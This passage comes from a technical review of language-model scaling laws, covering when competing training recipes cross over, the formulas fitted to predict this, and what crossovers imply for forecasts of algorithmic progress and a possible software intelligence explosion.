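A pure power law fitted to the smallest and largest tests of the recipe in the table above predicts a loss of 1.87 at the target, but the true value is 2.13. Repeating the runs at those two sizes would only make the team more certain of the wrong number. A run at the middle size would expose the mistake, because its loss would be 0.06 below the fitted curve. More small runs can reveal a wrong formula if they cover enough different sizes and the recipe's true loss curve already bends within the tested range.

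*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) starts from the premise that real curves bend away from a single power law at the sizes people train. A sum of power laws with different exponents is an obvious alternative, but over a narrow range of small runs the terms have nearly the same shape. Fitting therefore can't separate them, and slight measurement noise leads to large forecast errors.

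A more flexible formula can therefore make forecasts worse even if it describes the curve better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares a simple power law for benchmark accuracy with a formula that joins several power laws. Both predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within 3 percentage points on average. The simple law was slightly more accurate and usually held up better when the researchers changed which runs they fitted, although the flexible one sometimes won. A wrong formula distorts a comparison most when the two recipes' curves bend at different scales, because much of the error cancels when they bend in the same way.

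Small runs are least useful when training behaves differently at a scale they don't reach. In Xiao's experiment with a constant learning rate, for example, training became unstable at a width of 3,072. The losses of the nine smaller models showed no sign of this instability, so no formula fitted to them could have predicted it.

Marin had a similar surprise when it scaled up its recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. For about 70,000 steps, training went as expected, except that the loss spiked much more often than it had with 8 billion parameters. It also spiked more often than in Marin's 70-billion-parameter trials, so size alone doesn't explain the instability. Outside researchers disagreed about whether the spikes were acceptable or a sign that the run would fail.

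A small run can reveal such a change only if the team reproduces its cause. For repeated data, the team can do this by matching the large run's number of passes through the scarce dataset, but it has to know in advance what will go wrong. Otherwise it has to train larger models. In Xiao's test, one run of each recipe at 10^21 FLOPs, at most a quarter of the compute where the fitted curves crossed, would have shown the baseline ahead.

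## Whether better scaling laws can account for crossovers

A better scaling law helps a team choose between recipes only if it correctly predicts more winners than ranking the recipes at a single scale does with the same training compute. Single-scale ranking is hard to beat. In DataDecide, ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of the winners, and the best extrapolation methods only matched ranking at equal compute.

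A scaling law with lower prediction error can still rank two recipes wrongly. Suppose the true losses at the target are 2.130 for recipe A and 2.120 for recipe B. A law that predicts 2.200 and 2.190 is 3.3% too high on both, but it correctly puts B ahead. Another law that predicts 2.124 and 2.127 is off by only 0.3% on each, but it puts A ahead. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure prediction error and decision accuracy separately. They note that decision accuracy is a rescaled form of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

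A law could pass this test without predicting any crossovers, because combining runs of several sizes averages out noise. To account for crossovers, a law has to predict reversals that then happen.

### Separate laws for five optimizers

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, Soap, Shampoo and Scion, a relative of Muon that also limits the size of each update. The researchers trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. One family of models was based on Llama and the other on OLMo 2, each with its own dataset. The researchers tuned every setting at 50 million parameters and retuned only the learning rate at larger sizes.

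They first fitted Hoffmann's law, L(N,D), to each optimizer separately. To see how stable the constants were, they left out one run at a time and refitted the law. The table gives each constant's average and standard deviation across these fits.

| Optimizer | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4966 ± 4612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
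| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Shampoo | 3580 ± 4024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| Soap | 2175 ± 4723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

Leaving out a single run can change AdamW's fitted A by almost 100%, but the predicted losses barely change because a shift in α offsets the shift in A. For example, lowering α from 0.49 to 0.46 and A from 4966 to about 2800 leaves A/N^α unchanged at 300 million parameters and changes it by only about 5% at either end of the tested range.

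The constants are therefore a poor basis for comparing optimizers. Taken literally, they imply that Scion's loss will eventually be 0.31 below AdamW's, although both are trained on the same text. They also imply that AdamW has the largest exponents of the five optimizers.

### Two efficiency factors for each optimizer

To stabilize the fits, the team gave all five optimizers the same A, B, α, β and E:

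L(N,D) = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

Each optimizer has its own factors ρ_N and ρ_D, which measure how efficiently it uses parameters and data compared with AdamW. Both equal 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 learns as much from each token as AdamW does from two. The team fitted the five shared constants to AdamW's runs alone, then fitted only the two factors for each other optimizer.

| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_D, OLMo | ρ_N, Llama | ρ_D, Llama |
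|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Soap | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 |

The newer optimizers use data much more efficiently than AdamW and use parameters about equally well. The size of the advantage differs between the two families, so a factor from one family may not apply to the other.

Volkova and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to models below 1 billion parameters and predicting the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models. For every optimizer, the mean squared error was less than half that of the separate fits, so the typical error fell by at least 30%. The test extrapolated only a short distance, since the largest OLMo model in the fit was half the size of the target. The team did not count how often either method correctly predicted which optimizer would be better.

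On the runs in the fit, the shared law's reported errors for the four newer optimizers are about 3 to 27 times those of the separate fits. Some increase is inevitable with two free constants instead of five, but an increase this large suggests that the optimizers' curves differ in ways that two factors can't express.

### Which crossings the shared law allows

Call the factors of two optimizers p₁ and q₁, and p₂ and q₂, with p for parameters and q for data. The difference between their losses is

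L₁ − L₂ = (A/N^α)(p₁^(−α) − p₂^(−α)) + (B/D^β)(q₁^(−β) − q₂^(−β))

The irreducible loss cancels. If optimizer 1 has the higher factor for both parameters and data, both differences in brackets are negative. Optimizer 1 then has the lower loss at every model size and every amount of data, so no crossing is possible.

If optimizer 1 uses parameters better and optimizer 2 uses data better, the brackets have opposite signs. The losses are then equal at one value of the ratio of A/N^α to B/D^β. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, this ratio is proportional to N^(β−α), so it rises or falls steadily as the model grows and passes that value exactly once. If α and β are equal, the ratio doesn't change with model size, and the same optimizer leads throughout.

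In practice, the crossover can be very far away. With AdamW's exponents from the separate fits, Muon's ρ_N of 0.96 raises the parameter term by 2%, and its ρ_D of 2.08 cuts the data term by 24%. AdamW would lead only where the parameter term is about 12 times the data term. A team starting from a model with equal terms would have to train on about 700 times as many tokens to reach that point. In the Llama family, Muon leads on both factors, so it and AdamW can't cross.

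These limits conflict with the results of Wen and colleagues, who found that Muon's token savings shrank as models grew but increased with more data at a fixed model size. Their fits also predicted that AdamW would be slightly ahead at 7 billion parameters. With AdamW's exponents, the shared law can reproduce all of this only if Muon's ρ_N is above 1 and its ρ_D is below 1, but the fitted values of ρ_D are 1.41 and 2.08.

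Much of the law's stability therefore comes from assuming that most crossings cannot happen. A shared irreducible loss is reasonable for models that learn from the same text, but there is less support for shared exponents. Volkova and colleagues derive a scaling law for a simplified problem in which plain gradient descent has a data exponent of ω and an accelerated version has ω + 1. To reconcile this with their shared exponent, they assume a different mathematical conversion for each optimizer's loss. The theory itself suggests different exponents, which would allow more crossings.

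The choice of axis also matters. When the team replaced tokens with training time, Muon's factors became 1.22 for parameters and 1.01 for time, while Soap's were 0.92 and 1.44. Each optimizer is better on one factor, so the law allows their trends to cross. However, the time factors depend heavily on hardware and software.

### Getting stability from other assumptions

A team can also share the irreducible loss alone. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* does this with the formula

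L(C) = E + b/C^c + e/C^f

where E is the same for all optimizers and each has its own b, c, e and f. If all the coefficients are positive, two such curves can cross up to three times. The price is four constants per optimizer, which take more runs to pin down than two.

*Universal scaling law* (2026) instead gets more information from each recipe's own runs. When models of different sizes are trained at the same number of tokens per parameter, their losses at any fraction of training, such as halfway, follow a power law across model sizes with the same exponent as their final losses. Every checkpoint therefore helps determine a recipe's exponent, and there is no need to assume that two recipes share the same one.

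Another way to handle unstable fits is to account for their uncertainty when choosing between recipes. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) calculates the probability that a changed recommendation model will beat the existing one at full scale. A team might keep a change only if it has at least a 90% chance of improving the loss by more than a chosen amount. When two fitted curves are close and uncertain, this rule leads to more testing instead of an arbitrary choice. The probability covers uncertainty about the formula's constants but not about the shape of the curve, so it is reliable only if the formula is.

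Checking such probabilities against results is therefore worthwhile. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* checked its predictions of how training runs would finish, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

### Curves that bend

A plain power law has one exponent at every scale, so it can't represent a recipe that scales well up to some point and worse beyond it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power laws with smooth bends, which it calls breaks. With one break, the formula is

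L(C) = E + (A/C^α₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−α₁f)

The exponent is α₀ well below compute d and α₀ + α₁ well above it, where α₁ can be negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants, and with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence that it will extrapolate well.

This law could describe Xiao's last experiment, in which the bundle of changes fell behind its predicted curve at about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, but predicting that bend from the small runs is much harder. Suppose a recipe's exponent drops from 0.18 to 0.10 at that point. By 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, its reducible loss would be 20% above the original power law. At about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, the size of the largest run in Xiao's fits, it would be only 1% above if the bend is gradual (f = 1), and less than one part in a million above if the bend is sharp (f = 0.2).

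*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, such as parameters, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula can also represent a loss that falls and then rises, as happens when a model overfits or the learning rate gets too high. In principle, it could describe crossovers caused by repeated data or a poor learning-rate rule. To fit it, a team needs runs that vary each input and must hold some back to choose the number of breaks.

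The team compared this law with simpler versions and older formulas. The law extrapolated most accurately on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the losses of Hoffmann's models, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the usual additive law. These figures measure errors on one curve at a time, not whether the law ranks competing recipes correctly.

Caballero and colleagues also examined the limits of prediction with a puzzle on which a small network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. They simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged an unlimited number of runs. Even then, the law could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it, so repeating small runs can't replace a run near the break.

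### Letting parameters and data interact

Hoffmann's law adds a term for parameters to a term for data. Extra data therefore lower the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 models from an earlier project called Farseer and found that extra data helped larger models more. They changed the law by adding one constant, k:

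L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives Hoffmann's law. With k = 0.4, cutting the data term from 1 to 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.23 if the parameter term is 1, and by 0.34 if it is 0.25. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer models and a set the team trained itself.

The Farseer project's own law represents the same interaction by letting the data term's coefficient and exponent change with model size, and has nine constants. Videau and colleagues fitted the laws to Farseer runs that used less compute, then compared them on 112 of the runs that used the most.

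| Law | Constants | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's additive law | 5 | 2.34% |
| L(C), fitted separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters | 3 per ratio | 0.99% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.80% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.60% |

Part of Farseer's disadvantage may come from the difficulty of fitting its nine constants. The team tried several fitting methods, including Farseer's own, without much improvement.

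Fitting Skaling requires runs with unusual ratios of tokens to parameters. If α and β are equal and the ratio is fixed, the formula reduces to a power law with exponent αk, so those runs can't determine k. The team therefore recommends training small models on widely varying amounts of data, and models of many sizes on a small amount. On the Farseer models, these runs took about a tenth of the compute of the full set, and Skaling fitted to them had an average error of about 1% for larger models and 1.4% for longer training.

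Outside evidence is mostly favourable. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same interaction in another series of models, and Skaling predicted the losses of the 1.7-billion-parameter models in that series better than Hoffmann's additive law. But on Hoffmann's original runs and on computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and Skaling was about as accurate as the additive law. The best formula seems to depend on the data. In *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), one formula that uses the ratio of parameters to tokens had a third of the additive law's error on the Farseer runs, but twice its error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

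Skaling's accuracy doesn't necessarily help predict crossovers. If two recipes have the same k and E, k doesn't affect which is better, because raising two numbers to the same positive power keeps them in the same order. Adding k could therefore correct both forecasts without changing the predicted winner.

If each recipe has its own k, the law allows more crossings, but the irreducible loss E becomes even harder to estimate. On the Farseer models, adding k lowered the fitted E from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't believe the true value is near zero. The runs end long before the loss levels off, so lower values of k and E can fit them as well as higher values of both. An average error of 0.60% is also too large to separate close recipes, unless both forecasts miss in the same direction.

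### A law for data quality and repetition

The laws so far describe the shape of a curve without representing what bends it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, instead model a known cause of crossovers between datasets, the declining value of good text as a model repeats it. They divide web text into six groups by quality, from the best 5% to the worst 20%. They then estimate how much information a model gains from a mixture of these groups:

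I = log(K) × Σ f_d M_d (1 − e^(−λR_d/log K))

The sum runs over the quality groups, d. K is the number of training tokens, M_d is the number of distinct tokens from group d, and R_d is the average number of times the model sees each one. f_d is the value of a token from group d, which falls by about 60% from each group to the next. The constant λ grows with model size, so larger models use up a text's information in fewer passes. The predicted loss is 3.74/I^0.044, where "loss" means a score that the researchers calculate from accuracy on five benchmarks.

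Two of their mixtures show how the formula produces a crossover. The strict mixture takes 80% of its tokens from the best group, and the looser one takes 48%. Suppose the pool contains 500 billion tokens and λ/log K stays at 0.125. The table leaves out the factor log(K), which is the same for both mixtures.

| Training tokens | Passes through the best group, strict | Passes through the best group, looser | Information, strict | Information, looser |
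|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | under 1 | under 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 500 billion | 16 | 10 | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| 1 trillion | 32 | 19 | 30.0 | 35.3 |

At 25 billion tokens, the strict mixture's predicted loss is 1.5% lower than the looser mixture's, but at 1 trillion the looser mixture's is 0.7% lower. The law can predict this reversal from small runs because repetition is one of its inputs. Under the law, a 7-billion-parameter model using the same pool should take 55% of its tokens from the best group when training on 300 billion tokens, and 40% at 1 trillion.

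Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs, using three mixtures at each of nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then predicted results for new mixtures and larger models, up to one with 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15%, well below the gaps in the example, and the largest was 0.96%. They also used the law to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and that mixture beat the preset ones.

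The team came close to testing how well the law ranks recipes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 25 random mixtures, and the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76. If both sets of losses are roughly normally distributed, this implies a decision accuracy of about 77%. The law needed no training runs on those mixtures, which is an advantage over ranking them with small models. But the test models were no larger than the largest in the fit, and the researchers didn't train small models on the same 25 mixtures for comparison. A fair comparison would divide the compute of the 27 fitting runs among small models, one for each mixture, and count how many pairs of mixtures their losses put in the right order.

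InfoLaw also can't account for crossovers caused by repetition that raises the loss. In its formula, each extra pass over the data adds information, though less each time, so repetition can never raise the loss. But in Wang and Kanamori's experiments, going from 8 to 16 passes raised the loss of a 520-million-parameter model by 0.524.

A scaling law that allows for loss to rise with more compute may exaggerate that rise. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* examines a published law for repeated data and finds that, for small and medium datasets, its predicted loss rises again once compute passes a certain point. Better hyperparameters for large models delay this rise and can remove it. The law partly reflected how its developers set their hyperparameters, so it could predict a crossover that a well-tuned recipe would avoid.

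### Scaling laws for ability

Better measurement could also improve extrapolation. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues borrow a method from human testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With d = 2, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 increases its chance on a question of difficulty 1 from 12% to 50%. On an easy question of difficulty −1, the chance rises only from 88% to 98%.

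In this method, researchers first estimate z and d for every question from existing models' answers. They then give each new model 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to reveal as much as possible about the model's ability. Finally, they fit a straight line to ability against the logarithm of compute, extend it to the target compute, and convert the predicted ability back into a benchmark score. Their preferred version uses the probability a model assigns to the right answer, not just whether it answers correctly.

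Each dataset has its own line and slope. Two lines with different slopes cross once, so the method can predict a crossover on any benchmark, but not that the lead will later change back.

The researchers tested their method on DataDecide. They used 5 of the 25 datasets to estimate the questions' properties and ranked the other 20. They repeated this with five random splits and compared the method with older scaling laws that convert loss into accuracy or the probability of the right answer.

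| Decision accuracy of the preferred version | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Higher than the older laws | CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA |
| About equal to the best older law | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU |
| No useful trend | BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande |

The gains are valuable because they are on benchmarks where older methods have trouble. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to benchmarks whose questions are too similar to separate models. This explains only part of the problem with HellaSwag. Heineman and colleagues ranked datasets on it with 95% decision accuracy by using bits per byte at both model sizes, so the small models' answers do contain information about the later order, at least by that measure.

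The researchers compared their method's decision accuracy only with that of other extrapolation methods, not with ranking at a single scale. The method mainly reduces testing, to 50 questions per benchmark, and the small models still take as much compute to train.

### Comparing whole procedures

Most of these papers compare formulas on a fixed set of runs, but a team also has to decide which runs to do. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares choices of formula and choices of runs together. It trained over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 CLIP models, with varied sizes and hyperparameters, and then trained a statistical model to predict the loss of any further run. The statistical model can simulate 100 language-model runs in 17 seconds, whereas training them would take about 3,500 GPU-hours.

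The benchmark tests four ways of choosing training runs. Two follow fixed grids of model sizes or compute budgets, one picks settings at random, and one, called CARBS, concentrates on settings that have done well so far. Each must then extrapolate to 20 times the compute of its largest permitted run, using either a simple power law or Hoffmann's law.

No combination of scaling law and method for choosing runs was best for both CLIP and language models. With runs chosen by CARBS, Hoffmann's law predicted the losses of CLIP models much better than the simple power law did, but the simple power law was more reliable for language models. Across all four ways of choosing runs, Hoffmann's law usually predicted loss more accurately.

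Despite that accuracy, Hoffmann's law often predicted the best model size poorly, because that prediction depends on the ratio between constants that the runs barely determine. For CLIP models, the compute estimate C ≈ 6ND was also wrong. A power law fitted directly to the best model sizes worked better, provided the runs followed one of the grids. CARBS found low losses early, but its runs covered too narrow a range for this fit.

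*ScAn-Bench* does not rank competing recipes, and it may not be precise enough to rank them. Its simulated losses for language models have a typical error of 0.27, far more than the gap between most recipes. It does give teams a reason to choose runs the same way for every recipe they compare, because a difference between two fitted curves may otherwise come from the choice of runs.

### No law has passed yet

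None of these laws has yet predicted the winning recipe more often than single-scale ranking does with the same training compute. InfoLaw and the item response method come closest, because their predictions were checked across many recipes. The best direct evidence for extrapolation is still the earlier example of shortlisting repetition counts, in which straight lines fitted to three model sizes beat ranking at the largest size. That test covered only two datasets, and the ranking was not given the extra compute that the line fits used on the two smaller sizes.

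The token-based score developed by Patel and colleagues ranks the DataDecide datasets well with far less compute than ranking by accuracy needs, so a new scaling law should now have to beat ranking by a score like that, not just ranking by accuracy. For datasets, this test would need no new training, since the DataDecide models are public.

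## What crossovers mean for forecasts of AI progress

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend the scaling curve of today's best recipe to the compute that developers will have in a few years. But developers change recipes when another one works better, so the best loss at each budget comes from whichever recipe leads there:

L_best(C) = min(L₁(C), L₂(C), L₃(C), …)

In this invented example, three recipes have the same irreducible loss, and their exponents are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. The table gives their reducible losses.

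| Multiple of starting compute | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.600 | Recipe 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.456 | 0.461 | Recipe 2 |
| 1 million | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.133 | Recipe 3 |

A forecaster who knew only recipe 1 would predict a reducible loss of 0.251 at a million times the starting compute. Developers who switched recipes twice would reach 0.133. Recipe 1 would need about 570 times as much compute to match them.

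On logarithmic axes, each recipe that takes the lead has a steeper line than the one it overtakes, so the line of best results bends downwards. As long as recipe 1 follows its own scaling law, a forecast that extends its curve can only err by being too pessimistic. The forecast can be too optimistic if the recipe does worse than its law predicts, as Xiao's bundle of changes did.

The training recipe that will lead at larger compute may also not exist yet. In 2016, a forecaster could have extended the LSTM's scaling curve but not the Transformer's, because researchers didn't introduce the Transformer until 2017. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict a reducible loss at 10^23 FLOPs of 1.14 for the LSTM and 0.63 for the Transformer.

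### Parallel curves or steeper ones

To allow for new recipes, forecasters estimate how fast past ones improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from Hoffmann's law and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that grows with the year of publication, Y:

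N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. They treated the number of tokens the same way. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Their preferred model gives every recipe the same exponents, which rules out crossovers. They also tried models with different or changing exponents, which predicted held-out results almost as well (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91). The published results therefore could not show whether better recipes saved the same share of compute at every scale.

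In their own training runs, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the normalization, activation function or optimizer, and most changes saved less than half of the compute. Reversing four of the improvements made since 2017 hardly altered the scaling exponent, so those gains stayed roughly constant with scale. By contrast, in the comparison described earlier, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell.

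They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical large budget in 2023. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching to Hoffmann's rule cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

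The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and small changes in the LSTM's exponent have large effects when the trend is extrapolated five orders of magnitude. The abstract of the paper's conference version gives a total of 6,930, twice as much. More tuning might also improve the LSTM, which has had far less attention than the Transformer.

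The paper may understate another scale-dependent gain. It treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x saving, but Forethought cites two papers with larger estimates, 7x at 10^22 FLOPs and 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the saving grows with compute.

### Why there is no single yearly rate

When gains grow with compute, measured progress continues even if nobody invents anything. With the exponents given earlier for the Transformer and the LSTM, the Transformer's gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39. Compute budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the gain grows by about 70% a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63% for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, however, the same series has a constant twofold gain under their assumptions, so its measured rate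 of progress is zero.

Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent. If compute budgets only doubled each year, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would grow by about 30% a year instead of 70%. A forecast that assumed slower compute growth but kept the old rate of algorithmic progress would be too optimistic.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured progress at a fixed compute budget. Patel and Han combined public model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The saving from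 data may not carry over to larger budgets, because the best data filter changes with compute.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly later developers can match an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model used to reach a given level of capability.

| Estimate | Period | Training compute | Gain per year |
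|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | That of each published model | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Rising to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Fixed at 10^16 FLOPs | About 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Fixed at 10^19 FLOPs | About 1.9 times |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least needed for a fixed capability | 16 to 60 times |

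The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. MIRI's estimate includes improvements made after pretraining. Later developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which saves them a lot of compute but doesn't help the developer of the most capable model in the same way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates overall progress at about 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

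The assumed rate affects how long a limit on training compute would stay effective. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap could match one that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. If the compute needed fell 1.9-fold each year, the multiple would be 25, so the cap would stay effective for longer.

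### Could AI researchers speed up progress without more compute?

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics argue that limited compute would hold this back, either because researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas work or because the best ideas only help in large runs.

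*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes both arguments. In its survey of past advances, the largest ones, above all the Transformer, needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. Three improvements that work at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 3.5 in a model with 165 million parameters. An AI researcher limited to small training runs might find many improvements of that size but miss one as large as the Transformer.

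Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". It adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been wasted effort.

A statistical analysis also supports the sceptics. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* and attributed 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. However, if new recipes save more compute at larger scale, part of the difference that compute appears to explain also depends on having those recipes.

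Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has made much of the opposing case, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of data-centre chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. On Josephson's view, researchers don't need full-scale runs, but they still need far more compute than most people have.

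Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, addresses the argument that ideas need scale to pay off. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Past growth in training compute inflates the top of this fraction. In an example invented by Davidson, a company trains its 2025 model on 10^25 FLOPs and its 2026 model on 3 × 10^25. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the 2026 recipe appears 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company trains the 2026 recipe on only 10^25 FLOPs, the old recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so at that scale the new recipe is only 2.5 times as efficient.

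Davidson considers this correction small, because companies probably compare recipes every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In the example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 2 to 1.5, which still allows an explosion, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, which doesn't. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so even a modest correction could matter.

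Because of crossovers, Davidson's test could understate how much progress is possible without more compute. The test uses the company's 2026 recipe at 10^25 FLOPs, but the company chose that recipe for 3 × 10^25. A different new recipe might do better at 10^25, and researchers who had to keep compute fixed would look for it.

Economists describe the dispute in terms of how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments. One simple formula, in which each input is a poor substitute for the other, is

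S = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

where S is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all starting at 1. Ten times as much labour raises the speed to only 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If the speed is instead the square root of K × L, ten times as much labour raises it to 3.2, and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider whether such feedback could be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

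Recent evidence counts against the strictest limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI research at Anthropic in November 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from this assessment that additional labour, mostly from AI, had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck. This is hard to reconcile with the first formula, in which only unlimited labour would double the speed. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that the doubling happened while training budgets were growing, so it doesn't show what would happen with fixed budgets.

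Crossovers matter most for the claim that researchers must test ideas near full scale, but they support it only moderately. Xiao's bundle shows that small tests and extrapolation can both pick the wrong recipe. But small tests ranked about 80% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, and better ways of scoring the small models needed much less compute. Extra research labour could replace some compute by finding such scoring methods or tuning small models more thoroughly. When two recipes cross close to the target scale, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance.

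The Transformer, the sceptics' main example, is weak evidence for this claim. It already led the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 when trained on about 10^15 FLOPs, so a tiny experiment would have been enough to pick it. Its growing advantage is much better evidence that good ideas help more at scale, which doesn't require a crossover. However, nobody would know about an idea that loses in every small test and wins only in runs that no one has tried, so the historical record is probably missing some of the best evidence for the sceptics.

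Forethought points out that scale-dependence could also favour an explosion. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of improvement worthwhile, developers who could train on 10^32 FLOPs when an explosion began might find many improvements that don't work at 10^27. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. Better data could also get round the bottleneck, since Patel and Han found large savings from it at only 10^19 FLOPs.

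### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published rare data on how the best loss changes over several generations of models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the data and proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

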